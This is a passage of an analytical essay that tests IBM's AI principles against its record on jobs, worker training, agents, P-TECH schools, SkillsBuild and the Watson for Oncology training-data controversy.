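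How many jobs survive depends on demand. At 11,500 calls the company would need 92 agents, and at 12,500 it would keep all 100. The assistant cuts the labour cost of a call by a fifth, so all the jobs survive if that saving brings in a quarter more work. That seems unlikely for support calls, since customers don't complain more when complaints become cheaper to answer. It is much more plausible for software, where customers often want more than they can afford.

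A gain of 25 percent is slightly high for a real call centre. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied about 5,000 support agents at a software company and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by about 14 percent, and by about a third for novices. If demand stayed the same, a 14 percent gain would cut 100 agents to 88.

The company in the example may not have to dismiss anyone either. If 6 percent of its agents leave each year and it does not replace them, it will have 78 left after four years. The people who lose out are those it would have hired, and layoff counts don't include them.

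### What IBM committed itself to

IBM's January 2017 promise to extend "human capability, expertise and potential" fits the task reading, and its line about human control points towards the design reading. The promise included no commitment on the number of jobs. The later words "not replace" sound closer to one, but they apply to "human intelligence", which a company would still be using if it had 80 agents instead of 100. Rometty had been specific about jobs shortly before Davos, when she pledged that IBM would create 25,000, according to WRAL TechWire.

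The ethics board's 2023 paper is much clearer. It says that AI should support people and not act as a separate, autonomous entity, and that augmentation "maintains human responsibility for decisions", which is the design reading. It also adopts the task reading by saying that working with AI should leave people "upskilled – not deskilled".

IBM warned that augmenting one worker can make a colleague's tasks obsolete, which it called "shift-right intelligence-augmentation". For example, a manager who can now produce her own charts may no longer need the analyst who used to make them. IBM recommended planning and retraining in response. But its suggested measures of augmentation include cost savings, with labour costs among the items to compare before and after, so a call centre that cut 20 agents would do well on that measure.

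IBM's own examples also fit the design reading poorly. Its product AI Decision Coordination compares how well algorithms, people and the two together make routine decisions, and gives managers rules for who should decide what. A European bank used it on alerts about possibly fraudulent transfers. The bank's AI had already cut the number of false alerts, but the clerks were still overwhelmed and missed a lot of fraud. IBM recommended that the AI settle some alerts alone, since clerks had very little chance of spotting the 0.1 percent that mattered. Clerks would phone the client about others, and a specialist team would join them on the most suspicious. IBM said that AI-only decisions "may actually augment human performance in certain instances".

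This is partly reasonable, because a clerk who has to clear a flood of false alarms isn't exercising much judgment. But nobody at the bank now decides the alerts that the AI settles alone, and IBM sells the software that recommended this. This comes close to a clear breach of the purpose principle, although IBM could reply that the manager who adopted the rules is still responsible. On that interpretation, nearly every automated system would satisfy the principle, because a person would only have to decide once to let the machine make all later decisions.

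Keeping a person in the process does not guarantee that the person decides anything. IBM describes an investment bank that used AI to remove 30 percent of its irrelevant money-laundering alerts and to sort the rest by risk. The analysts checked the AI's assessments carefully at first, but after a few months they were following them blindly, which psychologists call automation bias.

Workers may also be blamed for decisions they had no power to make. IBM (2026), with Oxford Economics, surveyed 1,500 heads of human resources and 8,800 employees between April and June 2026. Forty-three percent of the employees said they get the blame when something goes wrong with AI, and 41 percent of the HR heads believed that employees may not feel safe challenging or overriding it. Where HR at least shared responsibility for which decisions stay human-led, 76 percent of employees felt safe questioning the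 AI, compared with 43 percent where HR only advised. The survey can't show that HR's involvement caused the difference, since companies that involve HR may also treat their staff better in other ways. But it does suggest that naming a responsible person is far from enough to give that person control.

### Why a vendor cannot promise jobs

IBM could sell the same assistant to two phone companies, one of which lays off 20 agents while the other keeps everyone and answers calls faster. IBM could in theory ban layoffs in its contracts, but it would struggle to tell which departures its software had caused, and clients could buy from someone else. A vendor that promised to protect jobs at its clients would therefore be promising something it does not control. This makes the narrow wording of the purpose principle easier to defend than it first appears.

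Still, IBM chooses how to sell its AI, and it has sold it partly as a way to need less labour. In May 2023 its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said that IBM's new tools would be able to do 30 to 50 percent of repetitive office work (Prakash, 2023, *IBM’s CEO says its new A.I. tools will be able to do*). In August 2026 he said that customers need help with, among other things, doing the same or more with fewer people (Millward, 2026, *IBM CEO Krishna*).

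IBM can also influence what happens to a client's staff when the client wants it to. Germany's federal employment agency automated mail routing, text recognition and some replies in its customer service centre. IBM's team worked with the agency's HR department and asked the affected employees which new areas interested them, and together they designed new posts and training. By IBM's account, the employees felt valued and included. The process was decent, but IBM does not say how many of them moved to new work or how many left.

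### IBM's own staff

IBM cannot attribute decisions about its own staff to a client. Krishna told Bloomberg in May 2023 that IBM would suspend or slow hiring for back-office jobs such as human resources. About 26,000 people held such jobs, and he said, "I could easily see 30% of that getting replaced by AI and automation" within five years. Ford (2023), in *IBM’s CEO expects A.I. to be so good at back office work*, calculated that this meant roughly 7,800 jobs. Krishna expected AI to fully automate tasks such as employment verification letters, but probably not to replace the evaluation of workforce composition and productivity in the next decade. IBM was still hiring programmers and customer-facing staff. A spokesperson said that the company had no "blanket hiring 'pause' in place", according to CRN's *IBM Explores AI, Automation To Replace Thousands Of Jobs*.

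By August, Krishna was saying that the press had "slightly misquoted" him. *IBM CEO who plans hiring pause for 7,800 jobs due to A.I* (Confino, 2023) reports his explanation that IBM would not eliminate the roles but would, for five years, leave them empty as people left at the normal rate of 5 to 6 percent a year. If IBM replaced nobody who left the back office, that rate would shrink its 26,000 jobs by about 5,900 to 6,900 in five years, most of the way to 7,800. The correction matters a lot to the people who would otherwise have lost their jobs, but the number of jobs ends up nearly the same.

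Krishna used the language of augmentation throughout. In the same interview he spoke of AI bots "augmenting or working alongside their fellow humans" and said that companies could "get the same work done with fewer people". He had written in *Fortune* that April that 50 HR employees with AI could do what had once taken 700, and that this freed many people for work such as career guidance. Working-age populations in many rich countries are flat or shrinking, and he argued that living standards would therefore fall without higher productivity. This is a reasonable case for automation, but it differs from the case IBM made in 2017.

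In May 2025, Krishna told the *Wall Street Journal* that IBM had used AI agents to replace the work of "a couple hundred" HR employees and had hired more programmers and salespeople as a result (Slashdot, *IBM CEO Says AI Has Replaced Hundreds of Workers*). One of IBM's systems, AskHR, automated 94 percent of routine HR tasks (Shibu, 2025, *IBM Replaced Hundreds of HR Workers With AI, According to Its CEO*). Krishna also said that "our total employment has actually gone up" because the savings allowed IBM to invest elsewhere (PYMNTS, *IBM CEO*).

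The figures in IBM's *Data and Policies* do not fit that last claim. They cover IBM and its wholly owned subsidiaries.

| Year | Employees | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 282,200 | |
| 2024 | 270,300 | −4.2% |
| 2025 | 264,300 | −2.2% |

IBM's headcount fell by 11,900 in the last full year before Krishna spoke, and it fell again in the year he spoke. It still fell if temporary and part-time workers and partly owned subsidiaries are included. Krishna may have been comparing with an earlier date. Bloomberg put IBM's workforce at about 260,000 in May 2023, which would make 270,300 an increase, but Bloomberg's figure is so far below IBM's own for 2023 that the two probably cover different groups of workers. SHRM, the professional body for HR staff, noted that IBM did not say when the HR reductions happened, so outsiders can't match them to a particular year.

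But the figures do not show that AI caused the decline. A couple of hundred HR jobs are only about 1 percent of the 17,900 jobs IBM lost over the two years. In November 2025 IBM announced further cuts, which it said would affect "a low single-digit percentage" of its staff worldwide, according to Bloomberg's *IBM to Cut Thousands of Roles in Focus on Software Growth* (2025). ITPro's *IBM layoffs loom as ‘single-digit percentage’ of global workforce set for cuts* reports that IBM described the cuts as routine rebalancing towards the skills its clients need and expected US employment to stay flat over the year. IBM may have left some of the lost jobs unfilled because AI now does the work, but it has not published how many.

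In February 2026, by contrast, IBM said it would triple entry-level hiring in the United States that year, "for all these jobs that we are being told AI can do", as its HR chief, Nickle LaMoreaux, put it. Constantz's *IBM to triple entry-level US hiring with roles recast for AI era* reported that the company would not disclose how many people that meant. It could be a few hundred or many thousands. IBM counts career changers and people returning to work as entry-level, according to Axios' *IBM plans to triple entry-level hiring this year because of AI* (2026).

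LaMoreaux said that AI could do most of the entry-level work of two or three years earlier, so IBM had rewritten the roles it was hiring for. Junior programmers once spent 34 hours a week coding and now spend more of their time with clients or on new products. Junior HR staff step in when a chatbot falls short, correct its output and talk to managers. This is probably the best example of the task reading in IBM's recent conduct, since the company automated much of the old job and designed a new one around what was left.

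LaMoreaux's reasons were commercial. A company that stops hiring juniors later runs short of mid-level staff and has to poach them from competitors at a premium of about 30 percent. Fortune (2026) quotes her prediction that the most successful companies in a few years will be those that "doubled down on entry-level hiring". She also said that anyone proposing such hires has to show business leaders the value juniors bring. If the commercial argument was enough to secure the funding, the purpose principle had little influence on the hiring.

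By September 2026 IBM was describing the choice between people and AI as a problem of cost and return. *Workforce economics reshapes AI strategy* (Knight, 2026) reports an interview in which Jim Kavanaugh, IBM's finance chief, called this "workforce economics". Finance and HR now consider together whether work belongs with people, AI or both, and whether the savings go to profit or back into growth and staff. Kavanaugh put IBM's productivity gains at $4.5 billion over three years and expected them to reach $5.5 billion in 2026. A company can make these calculations and still treat its staff well. But if the purpose principle shaped IBM's employment policies, one would expect IBM to have sometimes kept a task with people even though AI was cheaper. IBM's public statements about its workforce contain no clear example of this.

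### "Independent agency" and AI agents

In 2017 IBM predicted that its systems would not attain "independent agency". It now sells AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks and choose the next step without waiting for an instruction. In April 2026 it reported more than $1.5 billion of business in agents, assistants and the platforms that run them.

IBM Consulting uses "digital workers" heavily. Millward (2026) reported in *IBM Consulting’s Mohamad Ali Details ‘Human Plus Digital Labor’ AI Model* that Ali, who heads the business, said 6,000 were in use alongside 150,000 consultants. The number is hard to interpret because Ali counts anything that calls a large language model, which could include very simple tools. For a project such as a bank's website, IBM assigns 20 or 30 digital workers and about ten people. They share a chatroom where people can watch the specification,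 coding and testing over hours, days or weeks.

IBM did not define "independent", so it is unclear whether this refutes the forecast. The forecast was wrong if the word meant working for long periods without a person directing each step. IBM can still defend the forecast if "independent" meant having goals of one's own, and it wrote in its 2023 paper that AI systems "do not create their own goals".

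Its guidance is easier to test. According to IBM's *Best practices for augmenting human intelligence with AI*, AI should enhance human intelligence, "rather than operating independently of, or replacing it". The same web page advertises watsonx Orchestrate, IBM's software for building agents, as a way to "automate repetitive tasks". One can just about reconcile the two by saying that a repetitive task requires no intelligence, but the HR employees who used to do those tasks might disagree. (IBM's newest wording, "augment human capabilities", does not mention replacement.)

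Agents also make it harder for people to supervise the work, even when everyone wants them to. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study of the AI company by its own employees, reports that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so they built tools to monitor the agents. Anthropic uses AI far more than most companies do, and IBM's clients may be far from this point. But a person who checks a sample of the output through a dashboard makes far fewer decisions than the radiologist who signs each report.

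### How people use AI

The largest regular measurements of augmentation and automation also come from Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with IBM's. Anthropic (2026) sorts conversations with Claude into five types and counts two as automation: "directive" conversations, in which the user hands over a complete task, and feedback loops, in which Claude does the work and the user mostly reports back results, such as an error message. The other three types count as augmentation. In these, the user learns something, improves a piece of work together with Claude or asks for feedback.

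The balance between automation and augmentation has shifted back and forth. In Anthropic's *Economic Index* of September 2025, directive conversations rose from 27 to 39 percent of the total, and automation overtook augmentation on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, by about 49 percent to 47. Anthropic (2026) found augmentation ahead again in November 2025, by 52 percent to 45. By February 2026 augmentation had reached 53 percent, according to PPC Land. Anthropic suggested that product changes, such as file creation and memory of earlier conversations, contributed to the November shift. If so, product design affects how people use AI, at least in chat.

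Businesses that build Claude into their own software use it differently from people on the chat service, and their use is probably closer to what IBM's clients do. Anthropic reported that automation was still dominant in this business traffic in November 2025. Automation's share fell sharply by February 2026, though PPC Land attributes the fall to how the index classifies workflows.

None of these percentages measures the effect on jobs. In the call-centre example, every exchange between an agent and the assistant could count as augmentation, and 20 people would still be out of work. Someone can also hand a dull task to AI, which would count as automation, and keep the job.

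### Employment in exposed jobs

The best evidence on jobs comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used data from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI can do, and compared employment in each age group before and after generative AI spread in late 2022. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, employment fell by 13 percent relative to less exposed ones, even after adjusting for company-wide shocks. Older workers in the same occupations saw no similar decline. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate work, and largely absent where they mainly use it to augment their own.

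This is the strongest evidence that the distinction matters for jobs, but it doesn't settle the cause. Some economists told Axios that higher interest rates and over-hiring during the pandemic also affected technology companies in these years. Comparing workers within the same companies helps with that problem, but an employer might cut junior programmers and keep junior accountants for reasons unrelated to AI.

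Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab found no clear disruption across the economy as a whole when they examined in 2025 whether the mix of occupations had changed faster since ChatGPT appeared than it did when computers and the internet arrived. IBM's account of the entry-level plan cites the lab's view that fears of displacement are "largely speculative". The two findings are compatible, because young workers in a few occupations make up such a small part of the labour force that a measure covering every occupation could easily miss them.

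More recent evidence suggests that any replacement is more likely to show up in hiring than in layoffs. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (November 2026) draws on 66 interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees reported few layoffs but reduced hiring, and said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles around AI. Because the companies are all Anthropic's customers, the interviews are weak evidence of how common any of this is. Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic itself now hires for a smaller share of junior technical positions, and that its managers look more for autonomy and judgment than for technical expertise. Krishna's 2023 plan also worked through hiring. IBM's 2026 entry-level plan goes against this pattern, and its results will be worth watching if IBM publishes them.

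### Design or competition

Some economists think companies can choose whether technology aids workers or replaces them. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *The Wrong Kind of AI?*, argue that automation pushes workers out of existing tasks, while other technology creates new tasks in which people are useful. Workers do well when enough new tasks appear. They worry that companies automate too much, partly because taxes favour spending on machines over wages, and end up with systems that eliminate jobs while barely raising productivity. Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, argues that workers lose bargaining power when AI can imitate them, but remain indispensable and can claim a share of the gains when it makes them more productive. If these arguments are right, a principle that steered IBM's designers towards creating new tasks for people could do some good, even without any promise about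 jobs.

IBM's 2023 paper similarly says that managers often prefer to build the skill for a job into technology that organises lower-paid workers, while workers prefer to hold the skill themselves because it brings higher pay. It also describes a study in which IBM employees working in data science each thought their own work was too complex to automate but that AI could more easily take over other people's. Managers deciding about a call centre are in much the same position, because they are judging other people's work.

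The counterargument is that competition determines whether companies can keep their workers. In the call-centre example, a company that keeps all 100 agents pays 25 percent more in wages per call than a rival with 80. It can absorb the extra cost for a while if customers value the faster service, but not if they care mostly about price. The vendor also faces competition, because a client that wants automation can buy it elsewhere. In an example Ali gave from IBM's own business, a European pharmaceutical company was choosing between IBM and low-cost offshore providers, and IBM's mix of people and digital workers made it the cheapest bidder. Anyone who lost work as a result probably worked for one of those providers, so the loss would not appear in IBM's headcount or its client's.

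How much AI can do may matter more than either. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* presents an economic model that treats jobs as bundles of tasks. Users enter how capable they expect AI to be by 2030 and how widely they expect companies to use it. In scenarios where the economy grows at up to about twice its normal rate, US unemployment stays within its historical range. In the fastest-growth scenarios, society becomes far richer, but knowledge workers face worse wages and job prospects. These projections depend heavily on what the user enters.

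The argument from competition is strong against any promise about jobs, but weaker against reading the promise as one about design, because a law can bind every competitor at once. The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a major requirement, as IBM's 2023 paper noted before the law was adopted. A company that keeps a person in charge of a decision is then at no disadvantage to rivals in the same market, because they must do the same. Taxes that treated wages and software more equally could similarly narrow the cost advantage of automation, but IBM's principles oppose taxing automation.

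## The promise to help people acquire skills

IBM's alternative to taxing automation is training. In its corporate responsibility report for 2017, IBM wrote that AI "will change every job in some way", and gave this as its reason for training its own staff and promoting a type of high school called P-TECH.

A promise to train people is unusual among AI principles because a company can keep it without changing any of its products. It is also cheap to start, since an online course costs about as much to write for a million people as for a thousand. Software counts the enrolments automatically, but finding out whether the course got anyone a job is much harder, because somebody has to follow the learners for years and compare them with similar people who never enrolled. Enrolment figures are therefore a poor guide to how many people finish a programme, and a worse one to how many end up with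 different work or better pay.

### P-TECH schools

P-TECH stands for Pathways in Technology Early College High School. IBM, New York City's school system and the City University of New York opened the first P-TECH school in Brooklyn in 2011. Students can stay for six years and leave with both a high school diploma and a free associate's degree, the American two-year college qualification. They can start college courses while still in high school. An employer provides mentors, workplace visits and internships, and Brooklyn students who complete the degree are first in line for entry-level jobs at IBM.

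According to Fortune (2016), IBM gives the Brooklyn school no direct money but covers curriculum development, training programmes, internships and its employees' time. The school opened more than five years before IBM published its skills principle, so the principle can't be the reason it exists.

The model has since spread beyond IBM. In an announcement carried by EIN Presswire (2026), the P-TECH Alliance, a new non-profit that promotes the schools, counted over 600 of them in 28 countries, with 150,000 students. New state funding helped Texas go from 62 P-TECH campuses in 2019 to 312 in 2025. Some of the newer schools aim at shorter qualifications. Jamilah (2026), in *Mapping the P-TECH Landscape in the Dallas College Region*, found that about two-thirds of the 3,885 credentials P-TECH students had earned through Dallas College since 2022 were certificates and skills awards below the level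 of an associate's degree.

Few graduates seem to have gone straight to IBM. By June 2020 IBM had hired 35 early graduates directly from the programme as designers and developers, according to Getting Smart's *Students Earn AA Degrees and Job Offers as Grads from IBM Supported* (2020). Others came back to IBM after further study, but the article doesn't give a number.

IBM has preferred to talk about completion. In a release on PR Newswire, it said that 35 percent of Brooklyn's first class had earned both qualifications one to two years early, whereas only 20 percent of American community college students finish a two-year degree within three years. The comparison isn't very informative, because the Brooklyn students had chosen a school with a college programme and might have beaten the average anywhere. Andrew Hanson of Georgetown University told the magazine Diverse that he thought the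 model was more effective, but that "the bar is pretty low for these kinds of programs".

### The New York lottery study

New York's admissions system allows a much fairer comparison. When a school has more applicants than places, the city fills some of the places by lottery. *P-TECH 9-14 Pathways to Success* (Rosen, Alterman and colleagues, 2023) used 42 of these lotteries to study the city's first seven P-TECH schools, which had various employer partners. The non-profit MDRC did the evaluation with money from the US Department of Education.

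The sample was 3,161 students who started ninth grade between 2013 and 2017, most of whom had tested below grade level the year before. Of the full sample, 1,479 won a place and 1,682 did not. The researchers compared all the winners, including those who never enrolled, with all the losers, so the results measure the effect of being offered a place.

| Outcome | Won a place | Did not |
|---|---|---|
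| Internship during high school | 53% | 15% |
| At least one college-level course during high school | 46% | 20% |
| High school diploma within four years | 66% | 65% |
| College degree after six years | 5.9% | 3.5% |
| College degree after seven years | 13.3% | 8.0% |
| College degree after seven years, young men | 12.7% | 2.8% |
| College degree after seven years, young women | 14.2% | 13.6% |

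The schools clearly gave students more experience of work and college, but their effect on degrees is less certain. The six-year gap is small enough to be chance. The seven-year gap comes from only 491 students at the three oldest schools, nearly all of whom started in the same year, and a gap that large would turn up about 8 times in 100 even if the offer made no difference. Rosen and colleagues count this as statistically significant, but many researchers want 5 in 100 or less.

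The evidence for young men is stronger, and a larger sample had already shown a smaller gap among them after six years. Still, the seven-year result rests on about 23 graduates among 181 winners, compared with about 3 among 101 losers. It may also overstate the effect. Among students who started a year later, winners and losers had earned degrees at similar rates after six years. The pandemic disrupted more of those students' time in college, so it is hard to know which group is more typical.

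The offer may even have disadvantaged some young women. In the first year after high school, 32 percent of the female winners attended two-year colleges, compared with 21 percent of the losers. Rosen and colleagues worry that the free associate's degree drew some of them away from four-year colleges that would have accepted them.

The study did not measure jobs or pay, and most of the students were still in college when it ended. MDRC is now following P-TECH students in several states into their first years of employment, according to its *P-TECH Postsecondary Outcomes*. More degrees may not mean more pay. Technical Education Post describes a 14-year randomised study of ASAP, a CUNY support programme that takes over students from two of the seven schools. By the end, 57.7 percent of the students offered ASAP had earned a degree, against 50 percent of the control group, but researchers found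 no discernible effect on annual earnings in New York State. However, a 2026 working paper on nearly 1.7 million Texas high school graduates, described by K-12 Dive, found that students who earned credentials during high school were later paid 9 percent more, though they were no more likely to have a job. This is only a correlation, and students who earn credentials may well differ from those who don't.

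### Hiring without degree requirements

IBM uses the term "new collar" for skilled jobs that do not necessarily require a four-year degree. Opening these jobs to people without degrees takes more than teaching, because someone at IBM also has to choose them over candidates who have degrees. IBM (2023) reported that it had invested over $100 million in apprenticeships and new-collar programmes since 2022, but this figure does not show how many people without degrees it hired.

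Many other employers have announced they are dropping degree requirements. Sigelman, Fuller and Martin (2024), in *Skills-Based Hiring*, tested whether such employers then hire differently. The study was a joint project by the Burning Glass Institute, which researches the labour market, and Harvard Business School. The researchers treated each occupation at each large employer as a "role" and used job advertisements to find roles where the employer had dropped a degree requirement since 2014. For about 11,300 of these roles, they could use online career histories to see whom the employer hired before and after the change.

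In roles that dropped the degree requirement, the share of hires without a bachelor's degree rose by 3.5 percentage points on average. Only about 3.6 percent of all roles had dropped it, so the increase amounts to roughly 0.13 percent of all hires, or about 97,000 of the 77 million made each year in the United States. The 97,000 figure is rough because it assumes that the whole economy behaves like the large employers in the sample.

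Employers varied widely around the average. Thirty-seven percent of them made a lasting change and hired about 18 percent more people without degrees into these roles. Another 18 percent, including Uber and Nike, improved at first and then slipped back. The largest group, at 45 percent, changed its advertisements but hardly changed its hiring. This group included Amazon and Oracle, and technology companies were overrepresented in it. The study doesn't mention IBM.

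This is decoupling that researchers can measure. Sigelman and colleagues suggest that a manager deciding between two applicants will often still see a degree as the safer choice, even when the job advertisement no longer asks for one. They also offer a more innocent explanation, which is that companies in the largest group were already hiring more people without degrees and may have had fewer good candidates left to find.

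The people who did get these jobs seem to have done well. Their pay rose by about 25 percent, or over $12,400 a year, and 58 percent were still there after two years, compared with 48 percent of colleagues with degrees. I expect the pay figure overstates the benefit, since it relies on estimated salaries and people who change jobs often get a raise anyway.

The follow-up study, *Credential Fluency* (Rao, Weathers and Martin, 2026), from the Burning Glass Institute and the non-profit OneTen, covered more than 1,000 major employers. It found that dropping a degree requirement raised the share of hires with non-degree credentials by only 2 percentage points, according to BestColleges' *Employers Nix Degree Requirements, But Data Shows Most Still Value College*. The two studies measure different things, so the lower figure doesn't show that employers have become worse at following through. But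 it is discouraging for anyone who hopes certificates will replace a degree. BHEF's *Are Bachelor's Degrees Losing Their Importance in Recruiting?* points out that in IT, IBM's own field, the share of job postings that require a bachelor's degree is still rising.

### SkillsBuild and the 30 million

SkillsBuild is free and is by far IBM's largest education programme. IBM (2026) describes two versions. The open one is a website with over 1,000 courses in 20 languages, on subjects from AI to design thinking, where learners can earn IBM-branded digital credentials. The enhanced one, which IBM runs with local partners, may add workshops, mentors, projects and help finding work.

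In October 2021, IBM pledged to provide 30 million people with new skills by 2030 (IBM, 2021). In 2023 it added a second target, to train 2 million learners in AI by the end of 2026. IBM's *Impact in practice* still lists both targets.

Progress towards the larger target looks fast, but it is hard to tell what the totals count. When IBM announced the AI target, it said over 7 million learners had enrolled since 2021. A later total was 11 million people "engaged" with free training content. By December 2025, SkillsBuild had more than 16 million learners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *IBM Commits to Skill 5 Million Indian Youth in AI, Cybersecurity*. In June 2026, the number "reached" was 22 million, according to Lichtenberg's *The IBM executive tasked with retraining 30 million workers is changing how* (2026).

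People can enrol, engage or be reached without finishing anything, and these totals don't show how many completed a course rather than watched one video, or how many found work. The first 16 million took more than four years, so a rise of 6 million in about six months is surprising, although the 16 million may cover only SkillsBuild while the 22 million includes IBM's other programmes. At this rate IBM will probably meet the 2030 target early. When IBM announced training for 41,000 people in Malaysia in July 2026, it repeated the AI target without saying how close it was to meeting it.

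Training can raise pay when it is intensive enough. WorkAdvance, an American programme, trained low-income workers for jobs in particular industries. Two years after joining, participants were earning 14 percent more on average than they otherwise would have, according to PR Newswire's *New Findings Show That WorkAdvance Sectoral Training and Advancement Program Boosts Earnings*. The gain was 26 percent at the best site and zero at the worst, so the quality of the provider matters a lot. The enhanced version of SkillsBuild looks more like WorkAdvance than the open website does, but it isn't clear from IBM's totals how many people get it.

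SkillsBuild passes the timing test for crediting a principle, since the 30 million pledge came after 2017. It does less well on the test of cost to IBM. Justina Nixon-Saintil, IBM's chief impact officer, told Fortune that the AI training pledge was "both a societal and a business need". In June 2026 IBM expanded free access to Bob, its AI coding agent, to 20,000 colleges and universities through SkillsBuild, and students who learn to program with Bob may later want their employers to buy it.

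### Who pays when a job disappears

Nixon-Saintil also told Lichtenberg that a "continuous learning mindset" would matter more than any particular skill. In IBM's own research, 67 percent of executives expected mindset to matter more than skillset by 2030. This is sensible advice when the tools change every few months, but it also makes it easy to blame people who lose their jobs for not keeping up.

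A sceptic could go further and argue that training programmes shift the cost of automation to workers. If the 20 agents no longer needed in the call-centre example each earned $40,000 a year, the company saves $800,000 a year, minus the price of the software. SkillsBuild is free, but an agent who needs six months to retrain and find work loses $20,000 in wages, less any unemployment benefit, and the new skill may be worth little. The employer keeps its saving whatever happens to the agent. IBM opposes a tax on automation, which could make the employer share that cost. On this view, the free courses help IBM politically by making such a tax look unnecessary.

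IBM wrote in its 2018 principles that taxing automation or "penalizing innovation" is not "an effective substitute for investing in the workforce of the future". It also said that AI should benefit "the many, not just the elite few", and that preparing more people for modern careers, including new-collar ones, would spread the gains from growth.

This is partly right. A tax does not train workers, and it would be hard to design. Companies that bought the software and kept all their staff would still have to pay a tax on it. If the tax slowed productivity growth, it could also hold back wages.

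But if Acemoglu and Restrepo are right that the tax system already favours machines over wages, refusing to change it isn't neutral. IBM's answer also depends on training that works for adults who have lost a job, but the company's best-studied programme is for teenagers. The training with good evidence behind it takes much more than a free website, and somebody has to pay for it. IBM rejects a tax only as a substitute for training, and gives no reason in its principles why a government shouldn't tax automation to pay for retraining the people it displaces.

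## IBM's promise to disclose training data, tested on its own products

IBM's transparency principle is riskier for the company than its skills principle, which almost any training course satisfies. Outsiders can find out what went into a system and compare it with what IBM told people, as reporters did in 2018 with a cancer adviser and in 2019 with a collection of face photographs.

### What there is to disclose

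A company can be open about an AI system in at least five ways. A doctor who gets treatment advice from IBM's Watson would learn something different from each.

| What the company discloses | What the doctor learns | IBM's commitment |
|---|---|---|
| That AI is in use | Software helped to choose the treatment | Promised in 2017 |
| Data sources | Whether the system learned from real patients, and whose | Promised in 2017 for "major" sources |
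| Teachers | Whose judgment the system reproduces | Promised in 2017 as sources of "expertise" |
| Method | Whether it learned from patients' survival or doctors' preferences | Promised in 2017 |
| Reasons for one output | Why it suggests this drug for this patient | Absent in 2017, added in 2018 |

In its 2018 addition, IBM wrote that AI "must be explainable", but it promised only to make clear its "firm support" for policies that would ensure this. It could keep that promise and still sell a system that provides no explanation for its outputs.

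IBM never specified who should receive this information, but its reasons for the principle give some idea. In 2017 IBM wrote that people had to have confidence in its systems' recommendations. In 2018 it said more directly, "For the public to trust AI, it must be transparent." A document that only paying clients can read seems unlikely to earn the public's trust. When Banavar restated the promise, he also broadened it to "all major sources of data".

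The clause on client ownership can conflict with the promise to disclose training data. Ownership is a good reason to withhold the data, and sometimes the owner's name, but rarely a reason to withhold what kind of data it was. If a bank hires IBM to build a fraud detector from the bank's own card transactions, IBM can't publish the transactions, and the bank may not want its rivals to know that it is a customer. But IBM could still say that the system learned from four years of card payments at a European bank.

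IBM also licensed data for Watson from other suppliers, who might also want confidentiality. LESI's *How to Identify, Prepare and Package Data for Monetization in AI* (2024) bases its advice on contracts partly on IBM's typical clauses for Watson. But the 2017 clause mentions only what clients own, and IBM did not reserve a right to keep its training data secret for its own benefit.

### How doctors trained Watson for Oncology

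In 2012, IBM and Memorial Sloan Kettering, a leading cancer hospital in New York, agreed that the hospital's doctors would train Watson to recommend cancer treatments. A nurse or doctor at a customer's hospital typed in a patient's details and clicked "Ask Watson". The system then listed recommended treatments in green, alternatives in orange and treatments it advised against in red.

Reporters from STAT, a medical news site, sat in on a session to train Watson on bladder cancer. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a reprint of their September 2017 investigation, describes a meeting between five IBM engineers and three of the hospital's oncologists. They had to decide what Watson should suggest when a cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The options included removing the bladder, which the surgeon said seldom cured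 such patients, and more chemotherapy combined with radiation. Marisa Kollmeier, the radiation oncologist, said that without evidence "you don't know if something should be in green". The doctors still chose colours for the treatments because the system required an answer.

Later sessions were supposed to add real patients' cases, but Watson learned which treatments the hospital's doctors preferred, not which ones had kept patients alive. It also searched medical journals and displayed relevant studies next to its advice, but the advice was not based on those studies.

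At a hospital in Mongolia with no cancer specialists, doctors followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100 percent of the time, and their patients may well have received better care than before. Oncologists at a Danish hospital agreed with Watson in only about a third of cases. They complained that it gave too much weight to American studies, and they dropped the project. Both hospitals had good reason to want to know whose judgment they were buying, but the Mongolian doctors were less able to work it out.

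Many customers misunderstood what data Watson drew on. The head of thoracic oncology at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida told patients that Watson was "a worldwide consultation". The chief executive of a New Jersey hospital group believed Watson's database showed how clinicians around the world treated colon cancer and what had worked best.

### The slides of June and July 2017

Andrew Norden, the deputy health chief of IBM's Watson Health division, gave two presentations about the product's problems in the summer of 2017, and the slides circulated widely among the division's management. Journalists obtained parts of the slides and published the contents in July 2018 in STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show*.

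According to the slides, the training cases were "synthetic", meaning that doctors had made up the patients. The number of cases for the eight cancers listed ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer, and nobody had consulted a statistician about how many the system needed. One or two doctors had supplied the recommendations for each cancer, and some of their advice departed from the national guidelines that American oncologists commonly use.

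Norden reported "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". In one, Watson suggested chemotherapy plus the drug bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. The drug carries a warning that it can cause fatal haemorrhage and that doctors should not give it to patients with serious bleeding.

In the slides, Norden also criticized IBM's evidence that Watson worked. IBM and its partners had published studies of how often Watson agreed with doctors, which he described as "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely". He thought a rigorous study was very risky while IBM was already selling the system, because the results could embarrass the company or seriously damage its business.

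IBM, however, told customers that Watson compared patients with "thousands of historical cases". The claim appeared in product information on its website dated 15 February 2017, less than a month after IBM published the transparency principle. Around May 2018 John Kelly, the senior vice president responsible for Watson, said at an IBM event that Watson had "ingested all of the Memorial Sloan data, historic patients and results". Kelly also said it was critical for everyone involved to know what data Watson was trained on, much as Rometty had said in September 2017.

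### The replies, and which promises IBM kept

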